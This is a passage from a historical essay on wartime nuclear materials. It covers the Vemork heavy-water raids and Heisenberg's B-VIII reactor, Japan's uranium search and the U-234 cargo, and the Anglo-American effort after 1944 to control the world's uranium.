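But the cargo contained much less heavy water than its weight suggested. NOVA describes 15 tons (about 14 tonnes) of partly purified heavy water. Norsk Hydro's records show that the whole shipment contained about 500 kg of heavy water, an average concentration of under 4%. Most of the barrels held only 0.5% to 1% heavy water, so a few richer barrels must have held most of the 500 kg. Germany would have had to rebuild the equipment and concentrate the water further before its physicists could use it.

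### How much heavy water Germany lost

| Operation | Deaths | Heavy water destroyed | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshman, 19 November 1942 | 41 Allied servicemen | none | none |
| Gunnerside, 27–28 February 1943 | none | about 500 kg | 200–300 kg |
| American bombing, 16 November 1943 | 22 Norwegian civilians | little or none | about 1,700 kg by April 1945 |
| Sinking of the *Hydro*, 20 February 1944 | 14 Norwegians, 4 Germans | up to 500 kg | none |

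The losses come to about 3 tonnes. Nearly two-thirds of that is heavy water that Vemork never made, so the total depends strongly on the assumed production rate of 100 kg a month. Estimates of the actual rate in early 1942 range from about 80 to 120 kg.

How much heavy water Germany received is harder to establish. Park, Zhao and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, put Germany's total wartime production at 2,840 kg. If that includes the water destroyed at Vemork, the ferry's cargo and 140 kg lost when a pile blew up in Leipzig in 1942, about 1.7 tonnes remained. But they also write that Heisenberg's group took about half of Germany's heavy water to its last laboratory, where it used 1.5 tonnes. That would put the German stock at about 3 tonnes, which would fit if the 2,840 kg excluded the losses. The true figure is probably between 1.7 and 2.8 tonnes.

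The supply of heavy water available to Heisenberg's group stopped growing. According to Reed, the group used about 1.5 tonnes in an experiment in early 1944, reused it in another late that year, and used the same amount again in 1945.

### The B-VIII experiment at Haigerloch

In January 1945 Heisenberg's group was preparing its largest pile yet, B-VIII, in a Berlin bunker. As the fighting came closer, Walther Gerlach, who then directed German nuclear research, ordered it to leave. The group moved its materials first to Kurt Diebner's laboratory at Stadtilm, in central Germany, and then to Haigerloch, where a cellar had been cut into the rock beneath a castle.

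The physicists hung 664 uranium cubes on 78 wires from the lid of a metal tank 124 cm wide and high. Graphite surrounded the tank to reflect escaping neutrons, and ordinary water surrounded the graphite. They put a neutron source in the middle, pumped in heavy water and measured how many neutrons came out. The number rose as the tank filled, but the reactor was still not critical with all 1,400 litres in place.

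The German scientists were perhaps lucky that their reactor never went critical. Its only emergency control was a block of cadmium for someone to throw in. Heisenberg believed that a working reactor would stop heating up by itself at about 800 °C. Reed explains that he was wrong, because he had overlooked how neutrons behave in the moderator, and that even that temperature could have melted the reactor.

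In 1947 Heisenberg wrote that B-VIII would probably have gone critical with a relatively small amount of extra uranium. The following year he treated the pile as a sphere with a radius of 71 cm and estimated that it would go critical at about 80 cm. That is 43% more volume, and would have required about 2,000 litres of heavy water in total. *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025) points out that he was relying on a result he had worked out for spheres in 1939, although the tank was a cylinder.

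Modern simulations allow a better estimate because they give *k*eff, the reproduction factor for the pile at its real size, with leakage included. *A Neutronics Study of the 1945 Haigerloch B-VIII Nuclear Reactor* (Grasso, Oppici and colleagues, 2009) put it at about 0.85, which seemed to match a multiplication of 6.7 that Heisenberg had recorded. If 6.7 is the ratio of all the neutrons in the pile to those supplied by the source, then *k*eff is 1 − 1/6.7, or 0.85.

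Park and colleagues found that Heisenberg's figure compared neutron counts at two places outside the core, so it cannot be converted in this way. Grasso and colleagues had also modeled the chains of cubes as solid cylinders, which makes the calculated multiplication factor too low. Park and colleagues simulated the cubes individually and obtained a factor of 0.938. At that value, each generation of neutrons was about 6% smaller than the one before, and a single neutron would have led to about 16 in total before the chain died out.

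Their model also gives a factor of 1.116 for a pile of unlimited size, close to the 1.11 that Heisenberg and Karl Wirtz reported, which is a good reason to trust it. The materials were therefore good enough for a chain reaction, but the pile lost about 16% of its neutrons through its surface and in the surrounding graphite. The cubes were also too close together, with an average of less than 9 cm of heavy water between them, when a neutron needed nearly 20 cm to slow down fully. But B-VIII's small size was the main problem, since the best spacing would have raised the factor for an unlimited pile by only 0.011.

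Park and colleagues calculate that the German reactor would have needed about 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water to go critical, more than twice what it had of each. With fewer cubes it would have needed more heavy water, for example 3,600 litres with 1,400 cubes. They conclude that Heisenberg's claims were wrong. Heisenberg had also suggested putting extra uranium into the graphite around the tank, which their simulations did not test. This would have helped somewhat, but *k*eff was still well below 1, the value at which a reactor goes critical.

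### Would pooling the uranium have been enough?

Heisenberg and Diebner competed for materials, and Gerlach let them run separate experiments until almost the end of the war. Koeth and Hiebert found records of about 400 more cubes from Diebner's experiments and argued that this rivalry might have kept Germany from building a working reactor. Earlier modelling had suggested that B-VIII might work with 50% more cubes, or 996 in all, and the two groups together had about 1,064.

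The newer simulations, which Koeth and Hiebert co-authored, undermine this argument. Even the combined total was more than 400 cubes short of 1,500. But Germany could have made up the difference by melting down about one tonne of uranium plates. Heisenberg's group had used as much as 2.1 tonnes of these plates in early 1944.

Pooling would have brought the Germans closer, but it could not have made up the shortage of heavy water. The 3,390 litres in the calculation contain about 3.6 tonnes of pure heavy water, and Germany had at most 2.8 tonnes. The Germans needed at least another 800 kg from Vemork, which had stopped production in 1943. Hanging Diebner's cubes in the existing tank would not have solved the problem either, because B-VIII already had too little heavy water for its cubes.

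For a first reactor, heavy water was therefore the binding constraint by 1945.

### How long an undisturbed plant would have taken

In 1942, after their most successful Leipzig experiment, Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel estimated that a chain reaction would take about 5 tonnes of heavy water and 10 tonnes of uranium metal. At 100 kg a month, Vemork would have needed 50 months to make 5 tonnes. Production at that rate from January 1942 would have reached the total at the end of February 1946, almost ten months after Germany surrendered. Hans Suess, a German chemist who advised on the plant, had also judged that it would need at least five years at its existing capacity to make a militarily useful amount.

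If 3.6 tonnes of heavy water was enough, as Park and colleagues believe, the date would be earlier, at the end of 1944. Heavy water left over from 1940 and 1941 would make it a few months earlier still. So without the attacks, Heisenberg could perhaps have had a working reactor in the last winter of the war, provided that he had 1,500 cubes, arranged them well and was not driven out of Berlin first.

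The strongest case for the attacks rests on the German Army's plan to expand heavy water production at Vemork to 4 or 5 tonnes a year. If the expansion had been complete by early 1943, the plant could have produced enough to fill a reactor by the spring of 1944. But production never came close to that level. Even the highest estimate of how much heavy water reached Germany during the war is well below one year's planned output.

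Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb. At the rate of the American X-10 reactor, producing the plutonium for one Nagasaki-type bomb would have taken more than 20 years. A more powerful reactor would have been faster, but at the Hanford yield each load of 1,500 uranium cubes would have produced less than 0.9 kg of plutonium. One bomb would have required about seven loads, and Germany made only enough uranium metal during the war for about four. Germany would also have needed a plant to extract the plutonium, and had not started building one.

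### Did the sabotage stop a German bomb?

Rønneberg later said that London might have ended up "looking like Hiroshima" if his team had failed. Promare writes that the sinking of the *Hydro* prevented the Nazis from achieving their nuclear ambitions. Helberg recalled that after the war Churchill called the attacks on Vemork a major event in the struggle for atomic power.

The dates count against this view. The German Army had already cut its support for the project when Heisenberg briefed Speer and the heads of Army Ordnance and aircraft production on 4 June 1942 (6 June in Reed's account). No industrial program followed the briefing. Speer wrote in his memoirs that "we scuttled the project to develop an atom bomb by the autumn of 1942". The Freshman gliders did not take off for the plant until November 1942.

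Speer wrote this long after the war and had reasons to present himself well, but the small budget and the tiny output of uranium metal support his account. So do the secret recordings that the Allies made of captured German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, in 1945. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians have generally taken the recordings to confirm Mark Walker's argument that Nazi officials and scientists did not attempt a project on the American scale because they believed nobody could develop a bomb in time to use it in the war.

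The 1942 decision therefore better explains why Germany did not build a bomb. The attacks deprived Heisenberg of heavy water for a reactor, but his government had already decided not to pay for the reactors, factories and uranium that would have come next.

### What the Allies could have known

Hans Christofer Børresen, a Norwegian professor of medical biochemistry, has argued that the Allies kept attacking after the danger had shrunk, mainly because they kept too many secrets from one another. Officials concealed and ignored signs that Speer had dropped the bomb project. Nobody told Tronstad, who was planning the sabotage, that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and even the physicist Niels Bohr did not know. Physicists who did know failed to tell the officers and officials in charge how many years Heisenberg would need to collect the heavy water, run a reactor and extract the plutonium.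 Børresen thinks that with better information the Allies could have timed the raids better and avoided the deadlier ones.

The usual reply is that the Allies could not have known how far the German program had got. Neal Bascomb, who wrote a history of the sabotage, points out that they knew only that Germany badly wanted heavy water and that a reactor could use it. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, said the whole project was built on fear of a German bomb.

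This is a good answer to anyone who judges the raids by what historians learned later, but only a partial answer to Børresen, because the Allies already had much of the information he has in mind. The British had Halban and Kowarski's 1941 estimate of the heavy water a reactor needed, and Jomar Brun, who had worked at Vemork until the autumn of 1942, could tell them how much the plant made. Anyone with both numbers could have worked out that a German reactor was years away at the current rate of production. They could not have ruled out a much larger plant at Vemork, a second one in Germany or a reactor that used graphite, and a report that Speer had lost interest might have been a deception.

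Given what the Allies knew at the time, the Gunnerside raid was easy to justify. It destroyed five months' output of heavy water while the Germans were trying to expand production, and it killed nobody. The November bombing is harder to justify because it killed 22 civilians, although it permanently ended production.

Sinking the ferry is the hardest of the attacks to justify. Vemork had already shut down, and the cargo held about a tenth of the heavy water that Heisenberg thought he needed. Even added to the highest estimate of Germany's stock, the cargo would have brought the total to 3.3 tonnes, about 300 kg less than the B-VIII reactor needed to go critical. Officials in London did not know the size of that stock, but the saboteurs had asked whether destroying the cargo was worth the deaths it would cause, and the people who answered them could have done at least part of this calculation.

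## Japan's search for uranium ore

Germany captured far more uranium than it used, whereas Japan searched its whole empire and obtained only about half a tonne. The Japanese army authorised atomic bomb research in April 1941 under Yoshio Nishina at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo, where a small group tried to enrich uranium. The navy paid for a separate project at Kyoto under Bunsaku Arakatsu, who designed an enrichment centrifuge but never built it.

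### Prospecting in Japan and its empire

The search began before the army had a bomb project. According to Weapons and Warfare, the head of the army's institute for aviation technology followed foreign work on nuclear physics in 1938 and 1939. He then told an assistant to look for uranium in the empire and in places Japan might conquer. Prospectors eventually looked in Fukushima prefecture, Korea, China and Burma. Krebs (2003), in a review of Keiko Nagase-Reimer's history *Forschungen zur Nutzung der Kernenergie in Japan, 1938–1945*, reports that they searched all the territory Japan occupied and found very little.

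The best-known Japanese site is Ishikawa, a town in Fukushima prefecture, where about 130 schoolchildren dug for ore, according to a New York Times article reposted by the Baltimore Nonviolence Center (2011). One of them, Kiwamu Ariga, was in junior high school in the last months of the war. In History News Network's *Fukushima disaster revives interest in darker nuclear past*, he recalls that soldiers told the boys only to look for stones with brown or black spots. The boys hacked at the rock face until their feet bled in their sandals. An officer eventually told them that the stones were for a bomb.

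Korea was also disappointing. General Toranosuke Kawashima, who was in charge of army procurement, had hoped for a good supply from the Kikune mine, but it produced so little uranium that he "wanted to cry" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). Northern Korea also had plenty of monazite, a heavy mineral mined mainly from streams. According to a mailing-list message quoted by Vermeersch (2014) in *Korean geology*, it contains less than 1% uranium oxide. In Malaya the Japanese found more monazite in amang, the black sand left from tin mining. Some of this may have reached Japan, because the archive catalogue Cultural Japan lists a file on imports of uranium, thorium, monazite and amang before the surrender.

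Poor ore can supply a bomb program if a government processes enough of it, as the United States did with the Colorado tailings. If Korean monazite contained 0.5% oxide, Japan would have needed to process about 2,000 tonnes of it for one Hiroshima-type bomb, even with no losses at any stage. Nothing suggests that Japan built plants that could process that much.

Reports of large supplies from China are doubtful. Rider (2020), in *The Kuroda Papers*, refers to a uranium mining program in Manchuria, but says that little is known about the joint army and navy program it supposedly belonged to. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the American writer Robert Wilcox claims that Japan bought $25 million worth of uranium in China. At the prewar American price, $25 million would have bought more than 5,500 tonnes of oxide. The Manhattan Project had spent only $27.6 million on raw materials by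 the end of 1946. If Japan did spend $25 million, it must have paid extremely high prices for a small amount.

The usual estimate of Japan's total supply during the war is about 500 kg. *Was Japan trying to develop an atomic bomb?* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2007) compares this with the more than 100 tons that the physicist Masakatsu Yamazaki says a bomb required. Yamazaki's figure is reasonable for an inefficient enrichment plant, but Japan's supply was also far below the theoretical minimum for a bomb.

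The armed forces also asked for far too little. In 1944 the army's air technical department began extracting 500 kg of oxide from Kikune and requested another 500 kg before regular mining had started. The navy asked the munitions ministry for 500 kg that summer. The table compares these amounts with the minimum needed for one Hiroshima-type bomb, assuming that the 500 kg Japan obtained was oxide.

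| | Oxide (kg) | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained during the war | 500 | 424 | 3.0 |
| Cargo of the submarine U-234 | 560 | 475 | 3.4 |
| Army and navy requests, 1944 | 1,500 | 1,270 | 9.0 |
| One bomb, with perfect separation | 9,800 | 8,300 | 59 |

Even if the ministry had met all three requests in full, Japan would have had less than a sixth of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb. The requested amounts were for research and other military uses.

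### The requests to Germany

On 7 July 1943, army headquarters asked Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, whether Germany could supply pitchblende from Czechoslovakia. The Germans wanted to know what it was for, but Nishina did not want to tell them because he thought they would refuse to help a competitor. His assistant Kunihiko Kigoshi suggested saying that Japan needed the uranium as a catalyst, and in November the war ministry requested 100 kg of oxide for making butanol, an industrial alcohol. Oshima had understood from earlier messages that Tokyo wanted a ton, so he decided to order a ton instead.

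The Germans did not believe Nishina's cover story about butanol and refused to send the uranium. Kawashima then told them angrily that it was for atomic research, and asked, "What is going on here that you don't want to cooperate?" In late 1943 they agreed to supply it. The cover story had probably delayed the shipment.

Germany planned to send the oxide in two Japanese submarines. The first, Ro-501, left Kiel on 30 March 1944 and was lost on the way. The fate of the second shipment is unclear, and some reports say it never left Germany. Yoichi Yamamoto, a former army major, wrote in 1953 that Japan had received 500 kg of oxide from Germany by submarine in 1944. That would be nearly all the uranium Japan is usually estimated to have had, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

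### The cargo of U-234

Tokyo asked again in December 1944, and by February the Germans had collected 560 kg of oxide at Kiel. They loaded it in ten containers onto U-234, a large submarine. ORAU's *U-234* (1997) recounts that the submarine sailed from Kristiansand, Norway, on 15 April 1945 and was in the Atlantic when Germany surrendered. Its commander decided to head for the United States. Two Japanese naval officers on board killed themselves, and on 14 May the submarine surrendered to the American destroyer escort Sutton. PBS's *U-234* lists a total cargo of 260 tons, including mercury and parts for a jet fighter.

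If the cargo was pure natural uranium oxide, it contained 475 kg of uranium. Only 3.4 kg of that was uranium-235, so even a perfect enrichment plant would have needed 17 or 18 such cargoes to make one Hiroshima-type bomb. In a reactor, at the Hanford yield, 475 kg would have produced about 120 grams of plutonium, or 2% of what the Nagasaki bomb contained.

The uranium was probably not enriched, because Germany had no enrichment plant. Some people have wondered whether it was, because the packages reportedly carried the label "U-235", but the label may have been a mistaken version of the submarine's number. General Groves reportedly heard at first that the submarine was called U-235, which nearly gave him "apoplexy". The uranium is also unlikely to have been metal, since Germany had little uranium metal to spare.

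The oxide was probably meant for enrichment research, since Nishina had asked for more uranium and Japan did not have enough to meet all the requests. Japan may instead have wanted it as a catalyst for making methanol for aviation fuel. This explanation closely resembles the 1943 cover story, though it could still be true. The cargo would have arrived too late for Nishina, because an air raid destroyed his enrichment apparatus a few days before U-234 sailed.

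Witnesses disagree about when the uranium was unloaded at Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Wolfgang Hirschfeld, a member of the submarine's crew, remembered Americans unloading it in July and checking the containers with Geiger counters. Alexander Moffat, an American naval commander, wrote that it came off within a week of the submarine's arrival. Moffat's timing is more likely to be right, because the Portsmouth yard told the Navy on 28 May that it had already unloaded the containers.

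Nobody has established where the uranium went next. ORAU considers it possible, but by no means certain, that Oak Ridge enriched it for the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb did not depend on this uranium, because the Manhattan District acquired more than 16,000 times as much oxide as the submarine U-234 carried. The Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *Mysterious Cargo* notes that myths about the submarine have persisted.

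### Heavy water at Hungnam

Japan had a much better opportunity to make heavy water. At Hungnam in northern Korea, then called Konan, the industrialist Jun Noguchi had built hydroelectric plants and a huge fertiliser works that produced hydrogen by electrolysis. Vemork and Trail also combined hydroelectric power with hydrogen production by electrolysis.

The Austrian chemist Fritz Hansgirg came to Hungnam in 1935 to build a magnesium plant. He had just applied for an Austrian patent on making heavy water by catalytic exchange. Streifer (2020), in *Dr. Fritz J. Hansgirg and Heavy Water Production*, believes this was the first patent for the process. That September, Hansgirg wrote to a friend that Hungnam offered a "quite unique opportunity" to make heavy water on a large scale. He suggested a heavy water plant to Noguchi and made a similar offer in Manchuria.

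Neither offer succeeded. Saburo Tashiro, who had directed research at Hungnam, told American investigators after the war that his company dropped the idea because of equipment problems. Nagase-Reimer and the historians Walter Grunden and Masakatsu Yamazaki give much the same explanation and add that there were preliminary plans for a pilot plant. The company also had little reason to persist in the 1930s, since nobody had yet discovered fission and heavy water had few buyers. Hansgirg left for the United States in 1940, where the FBI arrested him as an enemy alien ten days after Pearl Harbor.

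Other countries made more use of Hansgirg's idea. In March 1940, engineers at the Leuna works in Germany told the chemist Karl-Friedrich Bonhoeffer about Hansgirg's patents, and the Germans later installed catalytic exchange at Vemork. When Harold Urey tried to patent the process for the Manhattan Project, the American examiner rejected several of his claims because Hansgirg had made them first.

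Japan relied on simple electrolysis to make heavy water, mainly at a Noguchi laboratory in Nobeoka, on Kyushu. The laboratory planned to make 100 millilitres of pure heavy water a month, but it was making about 10 by the end of 1942 and 50 by April 1944. At that last rate, making 5 tonnes would have taken about 7,500 years.

Hungnam may also have made heavy water. The newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* reported that a secret American investigation concluded the works had produced it with the navy since before the war. But only tiny amounts reached the physicists. HistoryNet's *Japan's Secret War* quotes Wilcox's report that investigators impounded 360 cubic centimetres, or about 0.4 kg, from Arakatsu's laboratory.

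A large heavy-water plant at Hungnam would not have been enough for Japan to build a reactor. The American heavy-water reactor CP-3 needed roughly six times as much uranium as Japan is thought to have obtained in total. Uranium would have been the limiting material for a Japanese reactor, whereas for a German one it was heavy water.

### The claim of a bomb test

In October 1946 the *Atlanta Constitution* reported that Japan had successfully tested an atomic bomb near Hungnam just before Soviet troops arrived. The reporter, David Snell, had served as an army investigator in Korea. His source, to whom he gave a pseudonym, was a Japanese officer who said he had been in charge of counter-intelligence at Hungnam. Wilcox revived the claim in a 1985 book and dated the test to 12 August 1945. According to History News Network, Wilcox cited a transcript of an interview with a Japanese counter-intelligence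 agent, so the two accounts may come from the same man.

Historians reject the claim mainly because Japan lacked the fissile material for a bomb. It had neither a working enrichment plant nor a reactor, and 500 kg of oxide could not have provided enough uranium-235 even with perfect separation. A secret project in Korea would also have needed many physicists, but there is no sign that many left Japan. American occupation officials dismissed Snell's story, and investigators questioned Japanese scientists who should have known about such a project. Grunden, who questions Wilcox's account in his own book, allows that there may have been an explosion, but an explosion near a large chemical works would not have to be nuclear.

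### Was ore what held Japan back?

In late 1944, American officials concluded that Japan could not mine enough uranium ore for a bomb. They were right, but Nishina's group had not yet progressed far enough for the shortage to matter.

The group was trying to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, using a tall tube of uranium hexafluoride gas with one hot wall and one cold wall. The slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 tend to collect near the hot wall, where the gas rises, so the gas at the top should become a little richer in uranium-235. By the spring of 1944 the work had almost stopped because the group had too little hexafluoride, and corrosion in the copper tube was causing further trouble. This was mostly a problem of chemistry, since half a tonne of oxide would make about 600 kg of hexafluoride, far more than one experimental tube needed. However, some of Japan's oxide may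 have arrived later.

Masa Takeuchi, who was responsible for the separator, took 18 months to get it ready. Shapley (1978) says in *Nuclear Weapons History* that American physicists set up comparable experiments in weeks. Takeuchi had to start from scratch because nobody assigned the Japanese physicist who had already done small thermal diffusion experiments to work with him. In February 1945 the group tested some of its product with RIKEN's cyclotron and found no sign of enrichment. According to Shapley, the cyclotron and separator were finally working together in April, when American bombers destroyed the building. The group might have improved its results with more time, but it had not enriched any uranium when the work ended.

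Even if RIKEN had built a working separator, the bomb it planned could not have exploded. Krebs explains that the design relied on slow neutrons, which cannot sustain a fast enough chain reaction.

The lack of ore could still have held Japan back indirectly, by discouraging the government from spending more. An army report in 1943 described the uranium shortage as serious, but the army told the scientists to continue. The navy's expert committee was more pessimistic. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee estimated that Japan would need ten years to build a bomb, and concluded that neither the United States nor Germany could finish one during the war. Japan's lack of ore cannot explain the committee's doubts about those two countries, so it evidently thought the engineering was too difficult for anyone.

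Japan also committed very few resources to the work. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center says the United States spent 400 times as much, while Nagase-Reimer estimates that it spent 2,000 times as much and employed 6,250 times as many people. Army and navy officers hid their work from each other, and the armed forces drafted many scientists who could have helped.

Enrichment therefore limited Japan's program before ore did. Nishina could not have enriched Sengier's 1,139 tonnes of ore even if it had gone to Tokyo instead of Staten Island. With a working separator, he would have run short of ore almost at once, because Japan's entire stock contained only about 3 kg of uranium-235.

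## The British and American attempt to control the world's uranium, 1944 to 1949

The United States first bought Congolese ore for the Manhattan Project. From June 1944 it also bought uranium jointly with Britain to keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union, after the war. General Groves reported in December 1945 that the two governments and their partners controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb less than four years later.

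### From the Quebec Agreement to the Combined Development Trust

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, mainly to settle how their countries would work together on the bomb. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it unless both agreed (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A new Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials. The committee could also adopt a plan to keep uranium from other countries, though the agreement itself contained none.

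Groves first had to find out where the world's uranium was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes his secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff searched tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. Groves also sent geologists to oil fields around the world. The chemical company Union Carbide set up a subsidiary to buy American ore, and its staff worked down the hall from the Army's Murray Hill office, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan, NY*.

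Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, so the survey's documents covered only the few deposits that people had happened to find.

On 13 June 1944 the Combined Policy Committee created the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium around the world. Thorium mattered because it turns into a fissionable form of uranium after absorbing neutrons. Groves chaired the Trust, which also had British and Canadian members. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project put the money into an account that Groves personally controlled and the usual auditors did not examine. By the end of 1947 he had deposited $37.5 million, more than the Manhattan District had spent on raw materials up to the end of 1946, although the two sums may overlap.

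Groves wanted a monopoly because he thought the United States would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He made this argument in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945).

### The reopening of Shinkolobwe

The Trust's most important purchase was in the Congo. When Groves asked in the autumn of 1943 about reopening Shinkolobwe, Edgar Sengier replied that the mine could yield another 9,100 tonnes of ore containing 50% to 60% oxide. But it had flooded, and he would need 18 to 20 months to get equipment, electricity and workers. The British led the negotiations because British investors held 30% of Union Minière's shares and the Belgian government in exile was in London. The two sides reached a deal in May 1944 and signed the contract in September. Draining and repairing the mine cost about $350,000, and diverting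 electricity from copper mines cost another $200,000.

The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, set out the terms in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944). Union Minière would sell the Trust ore containing about 1,560 tonnes of oxide, enough to fill five Hanford reactors and most of a sixth. Britain and the United States would help the company get the equipment to reopen the mine. They would have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the company had fulfilled the contract. Belgium could keep some ore for research and ordinary industry, but could not use it for energy without British and American agreement. In return, the two countries promised Belgium a fair share in any commercial power they produced from Congolese ore.

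In 1942 Sengier's company had accepted a lower price than the ceramics trade was paying, but it was now in a strong bargaining position. While negotiating two further contracts in 1945, it demanded that the price be tied to gold. American law did not allow this, so the United States paid a 15% premium on its share instead.

New machinery greatly increased production. The Congo delivered 770 tonnes of oxide between Japan's surrender and the end of March 1946, and 1,786 tonnes in the next three months.

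Britain had paid half the cost but received none of this uranium during the war. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee allocated everything to the United States until Japan surrendered. The British then proposed splitting all later deliveries equally, as the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records. Groves and James Chadwick agreed that the United States would keep everything delivered up to March 1946 and that the two countries would share later deliveries equally. Even the Trust's own members believed uranium was scarce, and officials feared that Shinkolobwe might run out of ore in 1947, though it did not.

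### What Groves's 97% measured

Groves reported the results of the world survey to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, in a letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). He divided the world's uranium into three groups.

| | Trust's countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing uranium | 97% | 3% (not named) |
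| Large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be worked commercially | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade deposits that might be worked in ten years or more, regardless of cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

Groves's figure of 97% described current output, most of which came from one mine. He credited the Trust's countries with barely a third of the low-grade deposits that a government could work if it ignored the cost. Later writers often misquote the 97%. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History applies it to all the world's uranium ore, and the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, applies it to all the known uranium.

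Groves thought that only the Soviet Union, and possibly Sweden, could challenge the Trust's countries in the near future. He dismissed Soviet ore as far inferior and probably unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". That reasoning would have been sound for a mining company, but Stalin's government could disregard costs.

Percentages were also a poor guide to whether a rival could build a bomb. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons (about 91 tonnes) of uranium and thorium. The Trust's countries were then producing very roughly 1,400 tonnes of oxide a year, judging by deliveries from the Congo and the usual Canadian output. If that was 97% of the total, the remaining 3% was about 43 tonnes a year, as much as the first Chicago reactor had used. A country that obtained all of it would reach Groves's minimum in less than three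 years.

Groves did not mention Czechoslovakia, although its Joachimsthal deposit was one of the few rich ones that geologists already knew about. He also did not mention the Soviet zone of Germany, across the mountains from Joachimsthal. He acknowledged that his figures were rough, that explorers might find uranium in China, Manchuria or Angola, and that complete control of the world's supply was impossible.

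According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Groves told the committee there was no evidence of rich deposits in the Soviet Union, and the committee heard that working the poor ones would take a revolution in extraction methods. The Trust planned to extract the world's rich ore as quickly as possible, and Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years. The Trust was also trying to gain complete control of the uranium in Portugal, which had enough for extensive experiments. The British had secured control over exports of monazite, which contains thorium, from the Indian state of Travancore, and mining there had stopped. Brazil had agreed to similar controls in July.

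Groves also warned the committee that governments around the world were starting to nationalise their uranium, which would make it harder to buy. The committee still confirmed that the Trust should seek exclusive control of all deposits. Patterson saw no alternative until other powers offered adequate assurances.

Groves wanted the survey kept secret even from Americans, in case some of them tried to profit from it. But Stalin learned some of the Trust's secrets from Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy at the British embassy in Washington.

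### How long Americans expected a Soviet bomb to take

Gordin has collected American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time expected | Year of first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–1965 |
| Leo Szilard, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
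| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960–1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | at least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | about 2 to 5 years | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

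Groves became more optimistic during the autumn of 1945. On 11 December he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren, according to a paper of the time in the online archive of the human rights group ICAAD. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and did not believe that a country ruined by war could build a whole new industry.

American industrialists encouraged him. According to the military affairs website War on the Rocks, an executive of Union Carbide, which ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, told a committee that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one like it. The executive may have been right that this would be difficult, but a plutonium bomb did not require an enrichment plant.

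Gordin finds that people with more secret information generally expected the Soviets to take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew how much uranium the Trust controlled, while most outside commentators did not. The outsiders' predictions were more accurate, though partly by luck. Forecasters kept saying "five years" as time passed, and they often meant different things by "having a bomb".

Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who had both held senior positions in the Manhattan Project, also expected the Soviets to take a long time to build a bomb. Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a study of American atomic intelligence, describes a consensus among scientists, officers and officials that 1953 was the earliest likely date.

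### Soviet uranium before 1945

The Soviet Union was short of uranium when the war ended. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, explains that the country's first important mine, Tiuia-Muiun in present-day Kyrgyzstan, had opened in 1908 to produce radium. Between 1923 and 1936 miners extracted only 5,000 tonnes of ore there, containing between 0.14% and 4.52% oxide, before they struck groundwater and the mine closed. Geologists found a second deposit, Taboshar in present-day Tajikistan, by tracing a radioactive rock in a museum collection to its source, but the ore there was also poor.

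Soviet scientists had trouble getting money to look for more uranium. The government wanted practical results, but the scientists needed uranium for the experiments that might produce them. They had 1.5 tonnes at the end of 1940. Germany's invasion in June 1941 stopped most of the work.

Stalin began to take the bomb seriously in the autumn of 1942, and the government reopened Taboshar. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. In late 1944 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD secret police, took over the uranium mines and sent prisoners from NKVD labour camps to work in them. By the spring of 1945 the NKVD had 430 tonnes of ore, which was much poorer in uranium than Congolese ore. That May, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, had seven tonnes of uranium oxide at his laboratory, about an eighth of what his first reactor would need.

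### The uranium found in Germany

In March 1945 Beria proposed sending teams to Germany to look for atomic technology and scientists. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that about 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went, at a time when Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. At Oranienburg they found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide, despite the American bombing.

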